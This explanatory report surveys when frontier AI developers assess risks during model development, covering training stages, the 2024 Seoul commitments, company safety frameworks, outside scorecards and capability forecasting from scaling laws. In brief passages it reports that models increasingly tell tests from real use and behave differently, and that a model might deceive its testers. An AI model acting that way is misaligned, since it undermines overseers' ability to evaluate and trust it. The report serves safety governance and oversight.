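# Do AI developers assess safety risks before training? When companies address safety in building a model

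## How a frontier model is built, and when its risks can be assessed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. The dangers developers most often test for are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability to act or do AI research without human direction. A developer can assess these risks before the model exists, during training, before its own staff use the model, before public release, or after release.

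A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model's outputs better fit the training examples. The model's abilities result from this process rather than being written in by the developer, who has to test the model to find out what it can do. Before training, the developer can examine only plans, data and other models, and so generally knows least about the model when it is easiest to change.

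### The stages of development

In planning, a developer settles the model's size, reserves computing power and runs small experiments. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that companies allocate computing power up front, so they can estimate the total for a run before starting it. Specific abilities are harder to foresee. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built a family of open models. These models are far below the frontier (the computing for the largest would cost about $2.75 million), but the order of work is much the same. The team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to one of 32 billion. Very small models score no better than chance on many mathematics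 and coding tests, so a small trial can show nothing about an ability that the large model will have. Anyone forecasting danger will meet the same problem. The team therefore measured how well the small models predicted the text of the test material, a score that starts to change at smaller model sizes.

Developers can still easily change almost everything at this stage, including whether to build the model. Some protections, such as securing a computing cluster against a capable thief, also have to start here because they take so long.

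Developers then assemble the training data. They gather text, images and code, remove duplicates, and filter out material they do not want the model to learn from. They can in principle know everything about the data, but there is too much to read. The main Olmo 3 training set, for example, holds about 6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). At this stage, developers can leave out a category of documents by filtering, though they lose some useful text too. Removing the same knowledge from a finished model requires training again or using "unlearning" methods, which Bengio and colleagues describe as sometimes fragile and liable to affect other abilities.

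Pre-training is the first and usually longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the testing of the first finished version, and used at most 1,024 chips. Frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. During the run they save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, which they can test. These tests give the first direct evidence about the model itself, but the evidence is often poor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, cautions in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model that has had no fine-tuning. It also describes a lighter method: tracking a few automated scores throughout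 the run and investigating if they depart sharply from the pattern of earlier models. At this point a developer can still stop the run, tighten security or change the data for the rest of the run. But it cannot recover the money already spent, and checkpoints can be stolen as soon as they are saved.

Post-training covers the later phases that shape how the model behaves and solves tasks. Developers show it examples of good answers, train it on preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. For Olmo 3, all of this took about nine days. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they answer, so testing a model right after pre-training may badly understate what the finished model can do.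 Developers can still change refusals, style and the choice of practice tasks fairly easily at this stage, but what the model learned in pre-training is harder to change.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. At this stage, testers have a complete model and can connect it to tools and to software that lets it plan and carry out long tasks. The developer can limit who uses the model and what it can reach, and can decide how closely to monitor it. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices compiled for the leading companies, the UK government said that a high-risk model can do harm before release if it leaks, if someone steals it, or through internal use alone.

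Release means making the model available to customers or the public. Developers usually publish a system card (also called a model card) with the model, describing its tests and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that closer testing of a model near a danger level takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something turns up. The evidence about risk is best at this stage, but testing can miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and behave differently in them. The developer can still add filters, admit users in stages or hold the model back. If it serves the model from its own computers, it can also withdraw it later, but it can't recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

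After release, monitoring shows how people actually use the model, which no laboratory test fully reproduces. It also has to track changes in the model's abilities, since better tools and prompting methods can raise them without further training. The developer can update filters, close accounts and restrict access, but only after the first harm has occurred.

### Assessing a risk and addressing it

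Established risk management distinguishes assessing a risk, which means finding out how large it is, from addressing it, which means doing something about it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI, drawing on ISO 31000, a general international standard. An organisation first sets its scope and criteria, then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe each outcome is, and evaluates whether the risk is acceptable. It mitigates the risk only after these steps, reducing it to an acceptable level.

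Assessing a risk and reducing it are separate steps, and a company can do one without the other. It might measure precisely how much a model helps a novice build a weapon and then release the model unchanged, or it might filter out dangerous training data as a precaution without estimating the danger. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a company "considered safety" at some stage unless they know which of the two it did.

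Two tools are meant to connect them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance. If tests show that a model has reached it, the developer must put stronger safeguards in place or stop. Thresholds are the core of most frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on testing and response that sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer has to show that the system is safe, and a failure to find danger isn't enough.

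### Three meanings of "safety before training"

People who ask whether a company dealt with safety before training can have quite different things in mind.

Assessing risks before training may mean forecasting what the planned model will be able to do. Developers base these forecasts on small trial models, older models and scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with computing power. A forecast assesses the planned model but does not change it.

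Or they may mean a design choice that addresses a risk, whether or not anyone has measured it, such as leaving out certain data or securing the computers before they hold anything worth stealing.

Or they may mean a gate, where someone with the authority to stop the run has to decide whether it goes ahead. A gate can be internal, such as a required board sign-off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes new institutions and a far stronger gate. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs, and later submit a structured case that each run itself is acceptably safe. Eventually, runs might need approval, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do.

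Suppose a company called Alder is about to train a large model. It removes papers on making viruses more transmissible from the training text and tightens access to its computers. These are design choices. Alder has no forecast of how good the model will be at biology or hacking, and it has no gate, because no one has the power to hold the run. It can still truthfully claim to have addressed safety before training. So could a rival that wrote a careful forecast, filed it, and started training that afternoon on unfiltered data.

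The three support each other. Without a forecast, the person deciding whether a training run can go ahead has little to base the decision on, beyond whether the security work is finished. The UK government combined them when it suggested what developers should tell the authorities before a run: the most computing power they plan to use, a description of the data, evidence from small models, predicted dangerous abilities, and a justification of why the run is low-risk enough to go ahead.

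How much of this work must come before the training run is disputed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts methods from older industries, argues for doing most risk work in the planning phase, because strong containment takes a long time to build and because work done well before release is less exposed to commercial pressure to meet a launch date. It still recommends testing throughout training, because forecasts need checking. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between types of risk. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to the model before it becomes a serious concern, so developers can address it closer to release. A model can be dangerous before any release if it might act unexpectedly even in a controlled setting, deceive its testers, or be valuable enough to attract a sophisticated thief.

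That distinction seems right about when harm can happen, but it is less useful for deciding when to act, because the easiest time to prevent a harm can be long before it could occur. A novice can misuse a biology-capable model only after release, but if the best protection is to leave the relevant data out of training, developers have to do that before pre-training.

### Which training?

The phrase "before training" is ambiguous because current model development doesn't really have a single starting point. The European Commission acknowledges that the way companies develop models makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Its working definition starts a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run, which smaller experimental runs may precede, and includes everything the same company later does to the model, before or after putting it on the market. Under this definition,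 a long new round of reinforcement learning begun months after release falls in the middle of the model's lifecycle, although the period just before that round is still "before training" for the version it produces.

Developers can make a model more capable without new pre-training. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the stronger model as Olmo 3.1. The effect may be much larger at the frontier. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis maintains that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove the gains for 18 months. If this is correct, a company that assessed risks only before pre-training would have assessed them once, before training the base model, and not again before developing the much more capable models built on it.

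Developers also do a great deal of training before the final run, which is the one people usually mean by "training". Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' research and development spending on computing went to final runs for released models. For OpenAI in 2024 it was about 10%. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it was roughly 23% and 12%, with wide margins of error. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. So a developer about to start a final run already has a good deal of evidence to draw on, and may already have trained a model that should have had its own assessment.

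The most useful evidence often comes from the previous model. The UK government recommended testing earlier models before a training run to see how dangerous abilities grow with size, so tests on one model are partly an assessment of the next. If the last model fell well short of a capability threshold and the new one is a small step up, the developer has good reason to expect the new one to fall short too.

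Much then depends on the size of the step, and raw computing power is a bad measure of it because methods improve. Developers therefore use effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that a redesigned 7-billion-parameter model matched its predecessor's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer operations. By that measure, an unchanged budget would count as 1 / (1 − 0.49), or about 1.96, times the effective compute. But on plain text prediction the saving was only 35%, which gives a factor of about 1.54. A rule such as "test again whenever effective compute has grown by a set factor" therefore involves a judgement about which score to use, and neither of these scores measures a dangerous ability.

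Inferring a new model's risks from the last model is also least reliable for large steps in ability, where it matters most, because the new model may have abilities that the older one showed no sign of. Small steps need little new assessment. For large ones, the Frontier Model Forum describes teams working through possible threats in advance, which can lead them to plan closer monitoring or change the training data. If testers failed to draw out an ability that the old model had, their estimate for the new one will also start too low.

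## What sixteen companies promised in Seoul, and what their policies say about timing

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). The commitments are voluntary, and they create no body to check on the companies and no penalty for breaking them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

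In the first of the eight commitments, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". A signatory must therefore assess a model before deploying it, but has to assess it before training only where that is appropriate, and the text includes no criteria for deciding when it is.

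In practice, each company decides whether a model needs an assessment before training. It also decides what counts as an assessment, which might be a one-page list of expected benchmark scores or a three-month study of small trial models. And it decides which stages of training the commitment covers, which matters when a company trains a base model once and then puts it through several long rounds of reinforcement learning. If a developer judges in good faith that a small successor to a well-tested model needs no assessment before training, it has kept its commitment. A rival that reaches the same conclusion about a model ten times larger has behaved much worse, but an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the commitment.

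The governments and companies left it to judgement when a model should be assessed before training. Some flexibility is defensible, since small steps in ability need little new assessment and requiring a full study before every run would mostly produce paperwork. But they could have tied the duty, for example, to runs above a certain size or to models that the developer expects to come near a danger threshold.

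Two of the other commitments leave less room for that judgement than the phrase suggests. Under the fourth, companies are to develop a model further only if they assess that the remaining risks "would stay below the thresholds", and in the extreme they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company that first looks at the risks once the model is finished can no longer decide not to develop it, so this promise seems to require some view of the risks in advance, at least for models that might plausibly cross a threshold. The seventh commitment asks companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the others, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. Read strictly, it means that a company that decided against assessing a model before training would have to explain that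 decision to the public, or at least to its home government, though a company could easily read it more loosely.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories; the other two are Magic, which builds coding models, and the chip designer NVIDIA. By that count, six signatories still had no published framework ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

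### What a company could disclose before a run

If companies do assess risks before training, they could tell someone. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, put the first and seventh commitments together and asked what a company could disclose before a frontier run, and to whom. His list has eight items:

- the expected start and end dates of training
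- the expected computing power, in total operations
- a description of the pre-training data, for example how much biological sequence data it contains and what the company has done to prevent tampering
- the expected level of ability, with an assessment of the potential risks and of whether the model will approach any threshold
- how the company will monitor ability and risk during training
- the location, ownership, energy source and total capacity of the computing cluster
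- the physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures in place
- which internal and outside teams will test the model, with what resources, and how many weeks or months they will have

Belfield argues that this would not be much of a burden, because companies already do "a lot of planning, internal checks, documentation and risk assessment" before a frontier training run and would only be passing on what they have. If he is right, companies already routinely assess risks before training but don't make those assessments public.

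He infers the claim rather than documenting it. He argues partly that a run is so long and expensive that a company must know when, where and how it will take place. This is convincing for dates, chips and budgets but much less so for danger, because a company can book the computers without knowing how good a model will be at virology. For the risk predictions he relies on the Seoul commitments themselves, arguing that companies "should have" forecasts of ability and plans for testing in order to fulfil their other promises. But he is inferring what companies do from what they promised, and he cites no internal document, interview or audit to confirm it. Companies almost certainly plan their runs in advance, but the claim that they also assess the risks then is plausible but unproven.

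The proposal doesn't really depend on the claim, though, because asking a company to disclose its forecast of dangerous abilities would reveal if it had none.

Disclosure would also let outsiders check the items against one another. Belfield points out that training time, computing power, the amount of data and the expected ability should be roughly proportional, given scaling laws. For example, a company might declare a cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Multiplying the three gives roughly 3 × 10^26 operations. If the company had also declared a total of 10^25, an official could ask what the other 97% of the cluster's work was for. This check can't show whether a model is dangerous, but it makes a deliberately low forecast harder to sustain.

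Advance notice would also give outside testers time to have staff ready when training ends, Belfield writes, whereas governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's announcement. His last item may be the most useful in practice. If a company said before training that testers would have eight weeks, it could still cut this to one as the launch date approached, but people would be able to see that it had.

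Some of the information on the list is sensitive. Dates and computing budgets can reveal launch plans and costs to competitors, and security details can help a thief. Belfield suggests that a company could state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its government which of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, it has reached. He mostly doesn't specify how much commercial information companies should disclose, saying only that someone must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, so a reluctant company could still withhold a lot.

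### When the frameworks require tests

A published policy shows what a company intends, or at least what it is willing to endorse publicly, but not what it did. The frameworks are still the best place to see whether each company replaced "as appropriate" with a firmer commitment when it wrote its own rules.

The table below uses the current texts of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta applied that framework to its Muse Spark model, according to the company's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). The entries for Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI rely on passages METR quoted in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed their rules, and later sections cover those changes. The entries for Chinese developers come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit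 that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies.

| Company and version | Earliest assessment promised | Tests during training | Before internal deployment | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, v3.1 (April 2026) | On checkpoints, "as appropriate" | For later versions of a model, after post-training runs; no fixed interval | Safeguards for "high-risk" internal use of models that reach its AI-research or misalignment thresholds | Full assessment before first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk trials |
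| Meta, v2 (in use by April 2026) | Outline of expected abilities and computing needs; no stated deadline | Warning scores trigger further tests; usually more tests near the end of training | Regular assessment of risk from internal use | Yes, with a preliminary assessment before more capable models go to limited trials |
| Microsoft (December 2025) | During pre-training | During and after pre-training; at least every six months for later improvements | Not separated from release | Yes |
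| Amazon (December 2025) | During training | "Ongoing"; no fixed interval | Not separated from release | Yes, and again before major updates |
| xAI (December 2025) | No timing rule | No timing rule | No timing rule | Pass marks for deployment |
| Z.ai | No published framework | None | None | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | No published framework | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | None | None | None |
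| Anthropic, v2.2 (December 2025, since replaced) | Preliminary check of new models | Full tests after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of improvements | Same interval, whatever the stage | Same interval; public summaries of test reports at deployment |
| OpenAI, v2 (December 2025) | A checkpoint during development, if forecasts point to severe risk before release | No fixed interval | Covers internal agents that are a large advance in ability | Every frontier model |

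No rule in the table requires a company to finish a risk assessment before training starts, though Meta's comes closest. For each frontier model, Meta outlines the abilities it expects, how it plans to deploy the model and the computing power it will need, and compares these with its own and other companies' models. The comparison identifies a "reference class", a group of similar models whose known risks serve as a first estimate for the new one. Throughout development, Meta tracks the model's performance against those expectations and uses the results to decide when to test further.

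This is a sensible forecast, but Meta doesn't commit to completing the outline before the training run begins. Like any inference from earlier models, the forecast will also be least reliable when the new model is much more capable than they were.

Of the rules that METR quotes, Microsoft's is the most definite about training itself. Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment", a first screening for signs of dangerous ability, during pre-training, after it, and again before deployment. A model that shows frontier-level ability then gets a deeper examination. Models in scope are also screened at least every six months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The screenings tied to training matter because frontier pre-training takes weeks or months, so a company could start and finish a run between two half-yearly tests. Naver instead aims to evaluate systems every quarter, and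 sooner if performance has increased sixfold, with computing power as a possible indicator.

Magic comes closer to requiring a check between one training run and the next. If a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, at the end of a training run, Magic has to put a full system of dangerous-capability tests in place before "substantial further model development". The threshold is crude, but it is numerical, and crossing it delays further development as well as release. G42, an Emirati company, relies partly on other developers' assessments. If its model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model known to be below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below it too. This takes little work and is often reasonable, but it makes G42's assessment only as reliable as the assessment of the outside model.

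### How Google DeepMind's interval disappeared

Google DeepMind once aimed to evaluate its models at fixed intervals. The first version of its framework set these at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress (Google DeepMind, 2024). This was not quite a promise, but an outsider could at least have asked whether the company was meeting its aim.

In the second version, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced both figures with an intention to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". It also added language from the Seoul commitments. For models that could show an exceptional increase in ability, the company would, "where appropriate", assess the likelihood of such capabilities and risks before and during training.

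That reference does not appear in the risk management process of the current version. Google DeepMind now carries out the process "as appropriate" on "various checkpoints or versions of a model", and a checkpoint can exist only once training has begun. Another small change came between versions 3.0 and 3.1. In version 3.0, as METR quotes it, evaluations "may be triggered" when either a pre-training or a post-training run finishes. Version 3.1 has firmer wording ("we conduct") but later timing. The company checks later versions of a model for material changes in ability when a post-training run finishes, and that passage does not mention pre-training.

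Suppose a developer last tested a model trained with one unit of effective compute and now plans a run of ten. Under the sixfold rule, it must test again when the run has used six units, with 40% of the computing left. It can then tighten security or stop the run. If the developer has no such interval and must complete a full assessment only before the first external deployment, it may still test at six units, but it can also finish training and post-training before doing the assessment.

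The interval also gave outsiders a way to judge the safety margin. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels, so that a model triggers an alert before it becomes dangerous. How far below depends on how much the model can improve before the next test. If that test comes after a sixfold increase in effective compute, the margin has to cover the improvement that increase can produce. Without a specified interval, nobody outside the company can tell whether the margin is wide enough. The company does reserve the option to test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress is faster than expected.

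This is less worrying because effective compute is a rough measure, and much recent progress has come from post-training, where a rule based on computing power may trigger at the wrong moments. Version 3.1 is also stricter in another respect, since it adds a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels for risks that are significant but less severe. Still, the company could have replaced a poor measure with a better one, and it is now harder for anyone to hold the company to its policy.

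### Tests before staff use a model

Rules for internal deployment are less extensive than rules for release. Google DeepMind ties its full capability assessment to the first external deployment, yet it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use of a model that has reached its thresholds for AI research. To know whether those safeguards are needed, the company must test the model before staff rely on it. It may well do so under its general process, but the firm requirement to test applies only later, in connection with external deployment.

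Meta promises to assess regularly whether internal use of its models could lead to catastrophe, and to give the authorities summaries "as appropriate". It tests the base model for hacking ability when deciding on internal use or continued development. Under its earlier framework, as METR quotes it, Meta would "stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold, the most severe level, if it could not mitigate the risk. The heading for that level is now "Develop with Mitigations", and development may continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The two versions may lead to the same decision in a clear case, but the newer wording leaves the company more room to argue in an unclear one.

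xAI's rules show a different problem. The company set exact pass marks for deployment: a system should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions in biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are clearer than most of what its competitors offer. But they measure how a nearly finished system behaves, including how well it refuses, and refusals mostly come from post-training and filters. A developer can't use such a measure to decide whether to start a run, or to judge what a thief could do with a stolen checkpoint.

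The three Chinese companies have published no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, so their conduct can't be compared with public rules of their own at any stage. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and confirmed two years later that it had no official framework "published (yet)". The companies may still do testing. The institute credits Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave, and Chinese regulation shapes what all three do and disclose.

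### What outside reviewers found

METR found that nine of the twelve policies, all but those of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA, cover when or how often to evaluate. Eight set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. But METR counts whether an element is present, not how strong it is, so Google DeepMind's risk assessments "at various moments" get the same mark as Microsoft's tests every six months. METR also introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it is not a fully detached observer, although it prints the passages so readers can judge for themselves.

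In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how strong twelve frameworks are. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and supported each of the 780 judgements with quotations and reasons. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the proposal to do most risk work in the planning phase. Siméon Campos co-wrote that proposal and also worked on the scoring. The standard is therefore demanding, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and partly the reviewers' own.

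Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a more telling figure, the peer ceiling, by adding up the best score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. The youth of the field can't explain the gap between 18% and 54%, because the ceiling contains only commitments that at least one AI company has already made. The reviewers do allow that low scores may be natural at this stage, and one can object that nuclear standards are the wrong yardstick for AI.

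Several of the weak points affect assessment before training. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without such a limit a company cannot judge whether a forecast risk is acceptable. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, which makes it hard to tell who could delay a training run. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance. Google DeepMind, for instance, may determine its specific safeguards only when a model reaches a danger level. A company cannot judge at the start of training whether its safeguards will suffice if it has not chosen them yet. Like the Seoul commitments, most companies' policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development.

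The study records written commitments, so it could underrate a company that tests carefully but writes little, and overrate one that writes well but does nothing. Many of its criteria match practices that won broad support in a 2023 survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues, which also included an item on risk assessment before training. That survey came a year before Seoul and recorded experts' views on what developers should do, so it can't show whether any of them did it.

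The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index comes somewhat closer to measuring what companies do. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts gave grades. Overall, Anthropic received a C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C; Meta a D+; Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−; and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. In risk assessment, where the experts judged companies' actions rather than their promises, the top three each received a C+.

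The scores should be read with some caution because the experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is a political position as much as a safety practice. The institute also can't verify what companies tell it. The larger limitation for this report is that none of the six indicators for risk assessment concerns assessment before training. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how testers draw those capabilities out, trials with human users, outside review, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws. Even the most detailed public scorecard of the industry therefore provides little information about whether companies assess risks before they start training.

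The company survey behind the index is more informative about internal deployment. The institute sent 35 questions to all nine companies in April 2026, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said the work was in progress. Google DeepMind also disclosed making very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release.

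The survey also asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment, meaning normal use by many teams in the company. The answers included both "before" and "after". The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". When the survey asked what level of testing OpenAI requires before such use, the company chose none of the set answers. It wrote that internal deployment becomes a risk in its own right once models are highly capable at hacking, that it was accelerating work on evaluations and safeguards, and that a monitoring system reviews the actions of its internal coding agents. Such monitoring can catch a problem only after staff have started using the model.

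## Forecasting a model's abilities before training it: GPT-4 and after

A risk assessment made before training is limited by how well developers can forecast the model's abilities. They can very accurately forecast a planned model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in a text, but they are much worse at forecasting its abilities. Most published tests of ability forecasts use school mathematics, exam questions and coding rather than dangerous tasks.

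### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

For GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models with the same methods and extrapolated from them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the scaling law that the company fitted to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used to train a model, which OpenAI plotted as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 has C = 1. L(C) is the model's final loss, which OpenAI measured on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computing power removes because even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong about the next token. The term aC^b is the part of the loss that more computing power reduces. It equals a when C = 1, and the negative exponent b determines how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

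The report gives no values for the constants, so the numbers in this example are invented. Three small models use 10^−8, 10^−6 and 10^−4 of the full run's computing power and reach losses of 2.30, 1.80 and 1.50. The first hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 0.50 and the second by 0.30, so each drop is 0.6 times the one before. In the formula, that ratio is 100^b, so b is about −0.11. The full run is two more hundredfold increases away, which should lower the loss by 0.18 and then about 0.11, to a forecast of 1.21. With unlimited further increases, the loss would level off at c = 1.05. The constant a is the difference between the forecast and c, about 0.16.

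Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the third model had been tuned slightly worse and reached 1.52, the same arithmetic would give a forecast of 1.28, tripling the 0.02 error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* how much tuning it takes to avoid this. They fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

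OpenAI's loss forecast was accurate, although the small models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The company also forecast results on HumanEval, a test that asks a model to write short Python functions, from models with at most one-thousandth of the computing power. For this it used a different law:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, P is a set of problems, E_P is the average over that set, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for every group except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

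The 15 omitted problems matter more for judging risk than the wrong prediction on the easy ones. The method works only if every small model solves each problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. A dangerous ability is quite likely to be one that small models never show.

The report also includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which the trend reversed. It tests whether a model can judge a bet by its expected value instead of its outcome. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did well.

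OpenAI made the loss forecast shortly after the run started, without partial results. It recorded the coding forecasts before training finished, using only information from before the run. The company could therefore have made both before training, but the report doesn't describe anyone using them to decide whether to start. OpenAI does argue in the report that knowing a model's abilities in advance can improve safety decisions, and it says it plans to register predictions for various abilities before large runs begin. A later section covers OpenAI's August 2026 forecast for its Astra model.

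### Why a forecast of loss is not a forecast of danger

Loss is an average over a very large amount of text. Instructions for growing a virus make up a tiny share of that text, so a model could become much better at virology while its loss barely changed.

Scores on a particular task can also jump. If a task has 20 steps and all of them have to be right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish the task less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 97% it succeeds 54% of the time. The underlying skill improves steadily, but a tester who counts only completed tasks sees almost no successes and then a sudden rise. Counting correct steps would show the trend much earlier, which helps with forecasting. But the harm comes from completed tasks, so the tester still needs to know how step accuracy converts into success.

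According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because of the probability that models place on the wrong options. If a larger model raises its probability for the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises one wrong answer from 15% to 35%, its score on that question gets worse. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

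A more encouraging result, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on, is that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody can list them in advance. But this holds only while the training data stays the same, so a developer that changes its data, perhaps to remove dangerous biology content, can't assume that the old relation between loss and ability still applies.

GPT-4 did about as well on multiple-choice exams before post-training as after it, so in 2023 one could assume that a forecast of the pre-trained model captured much of what mattered. That assumption is much weaker now that so much of the gain in ability comes from post-training, prompting and tools.

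### How often abilities follow a trend

Researchers outside the large companies usually can't afford to train a series of models of increasing size. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models instead. They collected standard test scores for 77 pre-trained models from 21 families and found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation. One of these, a general factor, explained nearly 80%, and within each family it rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power. They fitted their scaling laws to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones, including on tasks that others had said models suddenly become able to do at large scale. They also registered predictions in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, with good results.

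The same method used the results of much weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, in tasks where a model acts over many rounds. Programming ability was especially important. The prediction also used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so it was only partly an advance forecast. A developer that had only planned a model would have to forecast those scores first, and any error would carry over to the final prediction. Ruan and colleagues also predicted the gains from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, so some effects of better prompting are predictable.

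Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was very noisy or improved suddenly. Small changes in set-up also mattered. A second study included ten of the same tasks but differed in details such as the number of answer choices, and three of the ten behaved differently there. One commonsense test went from an irregular pattern to a clean trend.

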